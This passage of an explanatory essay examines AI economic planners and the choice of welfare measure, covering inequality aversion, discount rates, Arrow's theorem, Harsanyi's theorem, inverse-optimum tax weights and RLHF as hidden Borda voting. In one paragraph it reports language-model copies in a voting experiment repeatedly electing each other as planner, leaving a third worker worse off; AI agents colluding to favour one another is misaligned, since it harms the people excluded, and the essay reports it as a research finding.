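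AI central bankers are even more exposed to the risk that people will behave differently under a new policy. Rawat reports that Hinterlang and Taenzer trained one on a model of the US economy estimated from data for 1987 to 2007, years in which people expected the Federal Reserve to behave as it did. Its simplest rule for setting interest rates reduced the bank's measure of loss by more than 35 percent compared with common rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. As a sensible precaution, Hinterlang and Taenzer also tested their rules in eleven other models of the economy, and found that inflation and output still varied less than under standard rules. A tax planner that kept its advantage in eleven independently built simulators would be much more convincing than one that had been shown to do better only in its own simulator.

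The most direct answer to Lucas's critique is to try the new policy on people, as Koster and colleagues did. Their simulated players only imitated how people had behaved under earlier rules, so the researchers could not know that the AI's rule would win until new players had voted on it. But such a test can still miss strategic behaviour. Rawat cites a warning by Tacchetti and colleagues that models built by imitation can fail when people know they are being modelled and act strategically. A company facing a new tax has much more reason to do that than players in a short online game.

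### What the simulated workers cannot do

Workers in the AI Economist can only move around, gather, trade and build, so these are the only ways they can respond to the planner's taxes. They cannot train for a better job, because their skill never changes. They cannot hide their income, work for cash or set up a company to receive their earnings, which are some of the most common ways people avoid or evade tax. They also cannot invent a new kind of house, so a tax that discouraged all invention would do no harm in this economy, and the planner would not learn to avoid it.

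The experiments also mostly leave out migration. Guo and colleagues let capital leave a country with high taxes, but not households. When a surgeon moves abroad, the country loses her skill and her future tax payments, so a planner that ignores migration could set top tax rates too high.

Nobody in these tax experiments can lobby the planner, because the researchers fixed its score before the simulation began. The nearest thing to politics is the voting in Karten and colleagues' experiment. In one run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell as planners changed. Similar problems occur in human politics, but these arose among copies of one small language model, so the experiment can't show how often they would occur among people.

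The experiments also leave out disagreement about the goal. Each tax planner optimises one score at a time, and no worker can object that equality should count for more. A climate experiment that Rawat describes comes closer to including such disagreement. Biswas and colleagues trained policies with 100 different weightings of lower temperatures against higher economic output, and reported every policy that no other policy beat on both. People who disagree about the weights could at least see what they would lose under each policy, but they would still have to agree on which policy to use.

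## How the choice of welfare measure decides the policy

In the tax experiments, researchers chose each planner's score before training began. Rawat observes that engineers typically take the objective as given in this way and ask whether they can compute the best policy. But much political disagreement is about the objective itself, so parties could accept the same forecasts and still want different policies.

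### Three policies and one number

Suppose a town has three residents and three policies to choose from, and an AI has correctly forecast everyone's income under each.

| Policy | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 40 | 105 |

Any move from one policy to another makes somebody worse off, so the town cannot use Pareto efficiency to choose between them and needs a social welfare function instead.

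Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, proposed scoring a distribution by a single income, the one that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ, the formula is

score = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

where ε is inequality aversion, a number that says how much total income to give up for a more equal distribution. If ε is 0, the score is the average income. If ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is instead the geometric mean, which for three people is the cube root of their incomes multiplied together. If ε is 2, the planner averages 1/10, 1/40 and 1/100 for policy A, which gives 0.045, and then takes 1/0.045, which is 22.2. With that much aversion to inequality, three incomes of 22.2 would be as good as policy A, although they add up to less than half as much.

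| Inequality aversion | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 50 | 43.3 | 35 | A |
| ε = 1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.8 | B |
| ε = 2 | 22.2 | 33.6 | 34.5 | C |

Policy A ranks first when ε is below about 0.6, B when it is between about 0.6 and 1.8, and C when it is above about 1.8. Every row uses the same forecasts.

Replacing C with B takes 10 coins from the poorest resident and gives 5 to the middle one and 30 to the richest. Replacing B with A takes another 10 from the poorest and gives another 30 to the richest. Someone whose inequality aversion is 1 judges gains and losses in proportion to income, so they would accept the first change, which takes a third of the poorest resident's income, and reject the second, which takes half of what remains.

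*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes the value judgements in Atkinson's measure as those of a hypothetical independent judge. Real people's judgements differ a lot when researchers try to measure them. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket. Some is lost through administrative costs and because taxes and benefits weaken the incentive to work. Okun said he would tax a family with $45,000 to help four families with $5,000 each as long as no more than 60 percent leaked out. This implies an inequality aversion of about 0.43, so he would have chosen policy A. Someone with an inequality aversion of 2 would take a coin from a person with 100 even if only a hundredth of it reached a person with 10.

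Surveys usually give values between 0.2 and 2, and each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range. Researchers asked 3,000 Finns about a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth in which some of the money would be lost. Fewer than 30 percent supported it even at the smallest loss, which suggests a typical value below 0.5. The same people also chose between hypothetical income distributions, and most picked the least unequal one, which suggests a value of 3 or more. A planner would choose policy A if it used the first set of answers and policy C if it used the second.

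Changing ε, which sets the degree of inequality aversion, can reverse the ranking of real countries. Gaspar and colleagues calculated that in 2015 average household income per person was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. The United States still scored higher with ε at 0.5, but with ε at 1.5 Sweden scored $15,478 and the United States $14,404. High values of ε make a score depend heavily on the lowest incomes, which surveys measure badly, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Inequality aversion matters less when average incomes differ a lot. Even with ε at 2, most of the change in countries' scores between 2003 and 2015 came from changes in average income.

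### Adding up, giving priority, and protecting the worst off

Utilitarians add up well-being rather than income, and an extra coin usually adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's. So although economists often call ε = 0 the utilitarian case, a utilitarian would choose B if well-being rises with the logarithm of income. To see where the moral theories themselves disagree, we can suppose for now that the numbers in the first table measure well-being directly.

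A utilitarian then chooses A, because the total is highest. The economist John Harsanyi gave perhaps the best argument for this in the 1950s. Suppose you had to choose a policy knowing only that you were equally likely to be any of the three residents. You could expect 50 under A, 43.3 under B and 35 under C, so if you cared only about your own prospects, you would choose A. The main objection, which the philosopher John Rawls made in 1971, is that this treats the town as if it were one person. Someone who gives up a holiday now to save for a better one later gets the benefit herself, but when the town replaces B with A, the poorest resident loses half her well-being and somebody else benefits.

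Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Those who think it matters only slightly more would still choose policy A in the table, while those who think it matters a lot more would choose B or even C. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who gave the view its name, contrasted it with the belief that equality is good in itself. Anyone who believes that has to accept that cutting everyone under policy C to 30 would be an improvement in one respect, although nobody would gain, whereas a prioritarian would see nothing good in it.

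Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve (2009) objected that the extra weight makes little sense when only one person is affected. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that is certain to leave her with a welfare of 50, or one that gives her an even chance of 10 or 100. The risky treatment offers her 55 on average, so if the numbers measure what is good for her, she has reason to choose it. A prioritarian planner with ε at 1 would score it at 31.6 and give her the safe one. Some prioritarians avoid this by weighting people's prospects instead of how their lives turn out, but the planner then has less reason to reject a lottery that leaves one person with almost nothing.

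Maximin means choosing the policy that is best for the person who is worst off, which here is C. Atkinson's formula approaches it as ε becomes very large. Rawls defended a version of it for a society's basic institutions, though he applied it to things like income and opportunities, not to well-being. He argued that people who had to choose the rules without knowing who they would be, or even the odds of being any particular person, would protect themselves against the worst position. Policy C is also the easiest to justify to the poorest resident, because under either alternative somebody would have less than she has under C. The usual objection is that maximin gives no weight to anyone else. If a fourth policy gave the residents 29, 200 and 300, maximin would still select C because it gives the poorest resident one more unit. Even a prioritarian with ε at 2 would choose the fourth policy,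 which scores 70 against 34.5 for C.

Parson claims that Max, his imaginary planner, would have to use "some form of utilitarian summation" because it serves a liberal state, though he would allow extra weight for people who are worse off. But Rawls, a leading liberal philosopher, rejected utilitarianism, so a liberal state need not use it. Parson suggests that Max might not need an explicit social welfare function if it only corrected externalities and then divided the gains from each sale in a fixed proportion, but it would need one if it treated poor buyers differently from rich ones.

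### What the numbers measure

A planner designed to help whoever is worst off has to identify that person. Suppose a widow lives on 20 coins a week. She cannot read and has untreated anaemia, but she rates her life at 8 out of 10 and asks for nothing. A clerk in the same town lives on 60 coins a week and is in good health. He wanted a promotion and a bigger house, got neither, and rates his life at 4.

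The widow is worse off if the planner measures income, but the clerk is worse off if it measures reported life satisfaction or satisfied preferences, meaning how far people get what they want. A fourth measure is capabilities, which the economist Amartya Sen described as what a person is actually able to do and be, such as being healthy or taking part in public life. The widow is worse off by that measure because she can do much less than the clerk.

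Sen thought that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want less. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. A planner that relied on those answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

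Income is the easiest of the four to measure but leaves out what people can do with it. In another of Sen's examples, a disabled person may have more money than his neighbour and still be able to do less, because he has to spend the money on getting about. A planner that uses preferences doesn't have to decide what is good for anyone. But people make choices they regret, such as smoking or failing to save for retirement, and Parson points out that many businesses make their money from such mistakes.

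Parson's remedy is to give each person an AI assistant, which he calls Mini-Max. It would ask about your hopes and regrets, build a picture of what you want on reflection, and pass Max only the part relevant to the economy. Max might then raise the price of your third drink if you had told your assistant you wanted to drink less. This could help the smoker who wants to stop, but it would do less for the widow, who might tell the assistant, after careful thought, that she is content.

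Life satisfaction at least lets people judge their own lives, and some governments already use it. In 2021 the British Treasury suggested valuing a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 a year. But a clinic would add little to the widow's score if she already rates her life at 8.

Capabilities handle her case best, but somebody has to choose which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Sen declined to fix a list and wanted it to come from public debate. Nussbaum's list gives a planner a definite target, though a resident who prefers a life of fasting and prayer may resent being counted as deprived. Nussbaum replies that people need the opportunity to be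 well nourished and may choose not to use it. Sen's approach allows for local disagreement, but the planner has no objective function until the debate ends. Either way, the planner would also need weights to combine the capabilities into a single score, and combining them may be impossible if the values are incommensurable.

### A million in a hundred years

Policies also affect people at different times. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future benefits and harms against present ones. Economists often calculate it with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked on the problem in 1928:

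r = δ + μg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ, discounts well-being only because it comes later, while μ works like inequality aversion between generations. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as we are, so when μ is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth about a seventh as much to them as to us.

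In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, argued for a more gradual start. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate. The last column gives the present value of a harm of 1,000,000 that occurs in 100 years.

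| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4,700 |

Stern would therefore have paid over 50 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same harm. Growth is a question of fact, and an AI that forecast it well could settle that part of the dispute. But if both had accepted growth of 2 percent, Stern's rate would have been 2.1 percent and he would have paid 125,000 to prevent the harm, still about 26 times Nordhaus's figure.

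The rest of the gap is mostly ethical. Stern thought there was no good reason to count people for less because they are born later, and his 0.1 percent only allowed for the chance that humanity might not survive. The value of μ depends partly on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives, which is a factual question, and partly on a judgement about fairness between rich and poor. If future people will be richer, a stronger aversion to inequality (a higher μ) means spending less on them, which can be awkward for egalitarians. If climate change or war left them poorer than we are, g would be negative and the same aversion would mean spending more.

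Nordhaus's best argument was that money spent on preventing future harm could be invested instead. At 5.5 percent a year, 4,700 invested today will grow to about 1,000,000 in a century. A society that spends 100,000 now to prevent 1,000,000 of damage in a century could therefore leave its descendants much better off by investing the money and letting them pay for the damage. This is a strong reason not to waste money on poor projects. But it helps the people harmed only if someone actually invests the money, leaves it alone for a hundred years and gives it to them. High returns also come with risk, and they don't show that the people who receive them are right to ignore their descendants.

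Experts have come to disagree less since then. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 of them for a paper published in 2018. The median recommended long-term rate was 2 percent, and over 90 percent found some rate between 1 and 3 percent acceptable. Within that range, the value of the harm still varies from 370,000 at 1 percent to 52,000 at 3 percent.

Official discount rates have changed with governments as well as evidence. From 2003, the American guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, used 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental data. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025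 and restored the old one (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then restored the 1992 version of the guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 percent. Federal water projects have a separate rate, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) sets at 3.25 percent.

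Britain has kept closer to Ramsey's formula. The government's guidance set δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, then added 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, giving a discount rate of 3.5 percent. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 3 percent. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on δ and kept it at 0.5 percent, relying partly on expert opinion. They lowered growth to 1.5 percent, because the old figure reflected the second half of the twentieth century, and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point because rare economic disasters make saving more valuable. The result was 1.875 percent, which they rounded to 2 after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. They then added 1 percent for the risk of a typical project.

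Both British schedules use lower rates for the more distant future. This is how much the harm of 1,000,000 in 100 years counts under each set of rates:

| Rates | Value today |
|---|---|
| United States, 2023 guidance: 2% | 138,000 |
| United States, reinstated guidance: 3% and 7% | 52,000 and 1,200 |
| Britain before the review: 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects: 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78,000 |
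| Freeman and Groom, social insurance: 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339,000 |

The first figure is slightly too low, because the 2023 guidance also reduced its rate for distant years. The last row is for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. An official who moved a project from the standard category into that one would more than quadruple the weight given to its benefits a century from now, without any new evidence about those benefits.

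Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to publish one rate for each length of time and level of risk, and to stop testing the results with δ at zero. Using one rate makes it easier to compare a road with a railway, but it would also hide how much a decision about distant generations depends on δ. Perhaps because of this, they also recommend showing the undiscounted benefits for each period and doing a separate welfare analysis for effects more than 125 years away. For inequality between people alive today, they recommend using 1.25, where the guidance had used 1.3. Policy B would rank higher in the town with either figure.

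### Who is in the table

Suppose one more person lives downstream of the town, across a border, and pollution affects her income. She gets 10 under policy A, 40 under B and 60 under C. If the planner adds up everyone's income, the totals become 160, 170 and 165, so it chooses B. If it counts only residents, it still chooses A.

Governments face this choice when they estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Earlier US estimates covered the whole world, but the first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2020 that the new estimates were about seven times lower. A government has special duties to its own citizens, and its voters may reasonably expect it to spend most of their taxes on them, but giving no weight to the foreigners it harms is harder to defend. A planner could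 give foreigners a weight between zero and one, but someone would have to choose that weight.

A further problem is that policies can change how many people will exist. A country might have 100 people with a well-being of 50 each, or 1,000 people with 10 each. The second population has the higher total and the first has the higher average. Parfit showed that someone who maximises the total must prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which he called the repugnant conclusion. But someone who maximises the average must object to the birth of a happy child who would be slightly less happy than everyone else. Atkinson's formula divides by the number of people, so a planner that used it to compare populations would rank them by an average rather than by the total.

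Suppose the town also has a farm with 3,000 caged hens, and policy B would free them, making each hen better off by one unit. If the planner counts a hen's unit as a hundredth of a person's, this adds 30 to B's total of 130, and B beats A by 160 to 150. If the planner counts it as a two-hundredth, it adds only 15, and A wins by 150 to 145. Research into what hens feel could narrow the range of reasonable weights, but it could not settle whether equal suffering matters equally in a hen and a human, as many utilitarians believe, or whether humans should take priority.

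### Whether an AI could discover the right formula

Somebody could accept all this and reply that these questions have correct answers, which an AI much more intelligent than any economist could discover. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent leaned the other way.

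A realist would first have to show that the moral facts are precise enough to determine ε. There could be a fact that torturing people for fun is wrong but no fact about whether ε should be 1 or 1.25. This imprecision would matter little in the three-policy town, where B is best for a wide range of values, but it would matter more for an AI that set thousands of tax rates.

The realist would also have to explain how the AI could find those facts. An astronomer can check a prediction about a comet by waiting for it to appear, but the usual evidence for a value of ε is how people judge particular cases. The AI could help by pointing out to the Finns that their answers imply values of both less than 0.5 and more than 3, and by showing them how each value would affect actual families. Some might change their minds, but they could become consistent by moving in either direction, and the contradiction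 wouldn't show which way they should move.

Even if the AI found the true value of ε, people would need some way to recognise it. They can check each step of a mathematical proof, but if one AI said that ε is 1 and another said it is 2, it is unclear what anyone could check. An AI that gave 1.25 might have discovered a moral fact, or it might have taken the figure from the Treasury's review.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people value, so for them the AI would have to discover something else, most plausibly what people would agree on if they were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. An anti-realist would then need to show that people would agree under those conditions. Stern and Nordhaus were both well informed and good at reasoning, but they chose different values of δ. If people still disagreed under those conditions, the AI would need another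 ethical principle to decide whose views to follow or how to combine them.

The anti-realist would also have to explain why real people should be bound by what idealised people would choose. If the widow were fully informed about what treatment could do for her, she might want a clinic she has never asked for. But a planner that built it for that reason would be carrying out the wishes of a woman who doesn't exist, and the actual widow could reasonably expect to be asked first.

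## Whether votes or observed choices can supply the measure

A planner could ask the widow and everybody else what they want. The AI could then take a welfare measure from the public's votes, laws or survey answers, and its designers might not have to choose one. Because people disagree, the AI would still need a rule for combining their different answers into one objective function.

### Housing, health or transport

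Suppose a town can afford one project, and its three residents rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Housing | Health | Transport |
| Resident 2 | Health | Transport | Housing |
| Resident 3 | Transport | Housing | Health |

Two of the three prefer housing to health, two prefer health to transport, and two prefer transport to housing. Whatever the town builds, a majority would prefer something else. If the council first votes between housing and health, and then puts the winner against transport, transport wins. If it starts with health against transport, housing wins in the end. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. An AI that knew all three rankings perfectly would find the same kind of cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

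In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining people's rankings could meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking for society, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
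- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. His method always produces a ranking, but society's ranking of housing against health can change when one voter changes only where she places transport.

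Arrow's theorem does not show that the will of the people is an illusion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) says some writers have concluded this. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, such as the votes in DeepMind's experiment between an AI's rule and one rival. Also, not every set of preferences leads to a cycle. Suppose an odd number of residents disagree only about how much to spend on housing, and each likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite. The median resident's favourite then beats every other amount.

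Dividing money between people by vote is harder. If three selfish residents vote on how to share 90 coins, an equal split of 30 each loses to 45, 45 and 0, which loses to 0, 50 and 40. Two residents can always gain by taking from the third, so every division can be outvoted by another.

People could instead grade the options, and society could rank the options by their median grades. This method meets Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it relies on people meaning the same thing by "good" and "poor". If one resident calls a project good when it does no harm, and another reserves the word for projects that change her life, then a problem much like Arrow's comes back.

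### Comparing the widow with the clerk

Rankings leave out information that most people would consider essential. If the town takes 10 coins from the clerk and gives them to the widow, she is in favour and he is against. If the transfer goes the other way, their positions are reversed. A planner that has only their rankings would record one person for and one against in both cases.

Amartya Sen responded to Arrow by letting the planner use richer information about well-being. Measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough. Suppose the widow scores a clinic at 3 and a road at 1, while the clerk scores the clinic at 1 and the road at 2. The clinic wins by 4 to 3. But the clerk's scores would represent his preferences equally well if the planner multiplied them by five, and then the road would win by 11 to 8. To choose between these calculations, the planner has to know how a unit on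 the clerk's scale compares with a unit on the widow's.

Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody could test comparisons of different people's welfare by observation, so they were value judgments rather than scientific findings. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) describes how arguments like this persuaded economists to drop such comparisons, which left many with Pareto efficiency as their only criterion.

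Robbins was right that data alone cannot determine the scale. Hammitt (2026) similarly concludes that without an objective way to compare costs and benefits for different people, somebody has to use judgment to choose the weights that governments use in comparing them. But rough comparisons can settle many cases. In Sen's example, nobody needs an exact scale to conclude that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. An AI with good evidence about illness and hunger might make many more such comparisons reliable. It would have more trouble with the clinic and the road, where the answer depends on the exact scale.

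### Two tosses of a coin

John Harsanyi, whose argument for utilitarianism asked people to choose without knowing who they would be, published another in 1955 that doesn't need that thought experiment. It has three premises:

- Each person chooses between gambles consistently, by maximising the expected value of some utility number.
- Society, or its planner, does the same.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is too.

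Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. To see why, suppose a clinic would give the widow a utility of 1 and the clerk nothing, and a road would give him 1 and her nothing. The town could toss a coin to choose between the clinic and the road, or to choose between building both and building neither. Each resident has an even chance of getting 1 in either gamble, so the widow and the clerk are indifferent between the two gambles, and the planner must be too. The planner's utilities for the clinic and the road must therefore have the same sum as its utilities for both and neither. If building neither counts as zero, building both is worth the clinic plus the road, with no bonus for treating people equally.

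An egalitarian would reject this, because a coin toss between both and neither always leaves the residents equal, while the other gamble always leaves one of them with nothing. She would have to give up one of the premises, most plausibly the third. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If two equally sick people need the only bed in a clinic, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. But a planner that considers the two outcomes equally good cannot prefer the toss, since the toss has the same expected value as either outcome. Defenders of the premise can answer that a fair chance is part of the outcome, but the planner's utilities would then have to depend on how people were chosen as well as who got the bed.

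Even someone who accepts all three premises need not be a utilitarian. Sen and the economist John Weymark pointed out that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which may not measure how well their lives go. Suppose everyone is cautious enough to be indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their utility could then be the square root of their well-being, since the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between the square roots of 0 and 100. A planner that added up these utilities would choose two people at 40 each (a score of 12.6) over one at 0 and one at 100 (a score of 10), although total well-being would be lower.

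The theorem also leaves open how much weight each resident gets in the planner's formula. Choosing those weights requires the comparisons that Robbins called value judgments.

### Who should read the novel

Preferences about other people's lives cause a different problem. Sen's 1970 example involves the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel whose British publisher had been prosecuted for obscenity ten years earlier. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, thinking it would educate the prude, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

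If people are free to choose what they read, the prude leaves the book alone and the neighbour reads it. But both would prefer the prude to read it instead, so the result is not Pareto efficient. A planner that satisfied their preferences as fully as possible might order the prude to read a book he hates. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of the general result, the Pareto criterion can conflict with letting each person decide even one personal matter.

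They could make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the neighbour leaves it alone, but somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading. Alternatively, the planner could ignore preferences about what other people read. This seems the better solution, but the planner would need a rule for which preferences to ignore. It could easily dismiss a neighbour's objection to your novel, but his objection to your bonfire is harder to dismiss because the smoke drifts into his garden.

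### Reading values from tax rates

Governments also reveal something about their priorities when they set taxes. Economists can work backwards from a tax system to the weights that would make it the best possible one, which they call the inverse-optimum method. Saez's formula for the top tax rate assumed a government that only wanted revenue from top earners. Suppose instead that an extra coin for a top earner counts as g, where a coin shared equally among everyone counts as 1. The formula becomes

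t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

and rearranging it gives

g = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the tax rate, e is the elasticity of income and a measures how spread out top incomes are. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) cites an American top rate of 42.5 percent. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, that rate implies a g of 0.72, so a dollar for a top earner counts almost three-quarters as much as a dollar shared among everyone. If e is 0.9 instead, g is about zero. The same tax rate could reflect great concern for the rich, or no concern for them and a belief that they would earn much less if taxes rose.

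The Netherlands offers unusually good data because the main parties submit detailed plans to an official economic bureau before each election. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) calculates the weights implied by four parties' plans for 2002. All four plans gave more weight to middle incomes than to the working poor. Weights for the highest incomes were slightly below zero, so taxing them at lower rates would have raised more revenue, though this result disappears if top earners respond less to taxes than assumed. Although the parties disagreed strongly in the campaign, their weights were close to one another and to those of the existing system. The Socialist Party's plan differed most from the existing system, but even that plan raised the weight on incomes near the middle.

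Jacobs and colleagues call these "political weights" because parties also use tax plans to win votes and prepare for coalition talks. Many voters have middle incomes, and people who benefit from existing rules organise to defend them. The weights may also have other explanations, such as a belief that work is good for people in itself, which would justify taxing the working poor less than their weights alone suggest. But a planning AI that copied the weights could easily treat the middle class's electoral strength as a moral view that extra money matters less to a poor worker than to a middle-income one.

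Jessen found that Germany's system is optimal if an extra euro for the poorest tenth counts three times as much as one for the median. This result may differ from the Dutch one because the two countries have different values, but the German study also used a different method, with fewer assumptions about how people decide how much to work.

The weights implied by taxes also change over time. Lockwood and Weinzierl studied American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and estimated the welfare cost of unequal income growth since 1980. The cost was equivalent to 4.3 percent of total growth with the weights implied by taxes after a major reform in 1986, and three times as large with the weights from before the reform. Throughout the period, most Americans told pollsters that they wanted high earners to pay more, which suggests that policy had not followed their values. But in a new survey, people's answers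 depended on what information they received, so polls are not a neutral check on the tax system either.

Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, uses these weights in a way that doesn't require anyone to approve of them. He treats them as the cost to the government of delivering one dollar to people at each income level. If it costs $1.20 to get a dollar to a poor family through the tax system, a clinic that gives the family the same benefit for $1.10 is a cheaper way to help. This is probably the best use of inverse-optimum weights, but it doesn't tell a planner how much help to give.

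### An heir and a baker

The welfare formulas so far treat two people with the same income and well-being alike. Many voters would treat them differently if one inherited the money and the other earned it through hard work. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, let the weights on people's gains and losses depend directly on such differences. They call a tax system optimal if no small budget-neutral reform would raise the weighted sum of these gains and losses.

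Suppose a coin has a weight of 0.5 for the heir and 1 for the baker. A reform that moves one coin from the heir to the baker loses 0.5 and gains 1, so the existing system is not optimal. The planner keeps making such reforms until none is left, though the weights may change along the way.

This is closer to how people argue about taxes than applying a single formula to everyone's income. But the economist Itai Sher showed in 2024 that unless the weights have a utilitarian structure, the comparisons they support between small tax changes can be inconsistent when combined. A planner could make a series of reforms that each looked like an improvement and end up with the tax system it started with, much like the council with its three projects. Someone also has to choose the weights, and the public may disagree about the heir as much as about the budget.

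### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models already turn the judgments of many people into one score. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A program then scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero predicts 50 percent, and a gap of one predicts 73 percent. The developer then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. A planning AI could learn to score budgets the same way.

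This method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when people really disagree, the method ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, which is equivalent to Borda's method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box" for this reason.

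Suppose 70 of 100 residents rank housing first, health second and transport third, while the other 30 rank health first, transport second and housing third. Someone then adds a second transport plan that differs only in the colour of the buses. This is each plan's average share of comparisons won:

| | With three plans | With the second transport plan |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 70% | 70% |
| Health | 65% | 77% |
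| Transport (either plan) | 15% | 27% |

Health now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and 70 percent still prefer housing. Every resident prefers health to transport, so each extra version of the transport plan adds another comparison that health wins. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious risk for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. They also note that developers often replace people's divided judgments with the majority's choice before training. In this example, housing would then win with either list, so what looks like routine data cleaning would change what the town builds.

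The Borda result is not always worse than the majority's choice. The method favours options that most people find acceptable, and 30 residents rank housing last. But whether a society should prefer a compromise to a majority's favourite is a political question.

Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make such choices openly, using social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what they are asked and how to combine the answers. Later research, including *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), has looked for training methods that guarantee particular properties. Such methods could stop a duplicate bus plan from changing the result, but someone still has to choose which properties to guarantee, because Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings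 can satisfy every reasonable property.

### Whose answers, to which questions

Developers usually collect comparisons from a small group of paid raters and use them to predict what everyone else would prefer. A government could instead survey a random sample of its citizens, which would be fairer, but it would still have to decide whether to include children or people who live downstream across the border. People who are not yet born cannot answer, so somebody has to speak for them.

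Equal votes also don't reflect how much people have at stake. If 60 residents would each gain 1 unit of welfare from a project and 40 would each lose 10, a majority would approve it despite a net loss of 340. The planner could give more weight to people who say they have more to lose, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate.

The wording of the questions matters too, as the Finnish survey on inequality showed. An AI that asked people to reconsider inconsistent answers would strongly influence what they said next, because it would choose which examples to show them and in what order.

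People may also answer strategically once they know how the planner will use their answers. In the example with two transport plans, the 70 residents who want housing could falsely rank health last. Health's average would then fall from 77 to 30 percent, and housing would win. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying his method was for honest people. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that always picks a single winner from at least three possible winners either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards voters for misrepresenting their preferences.

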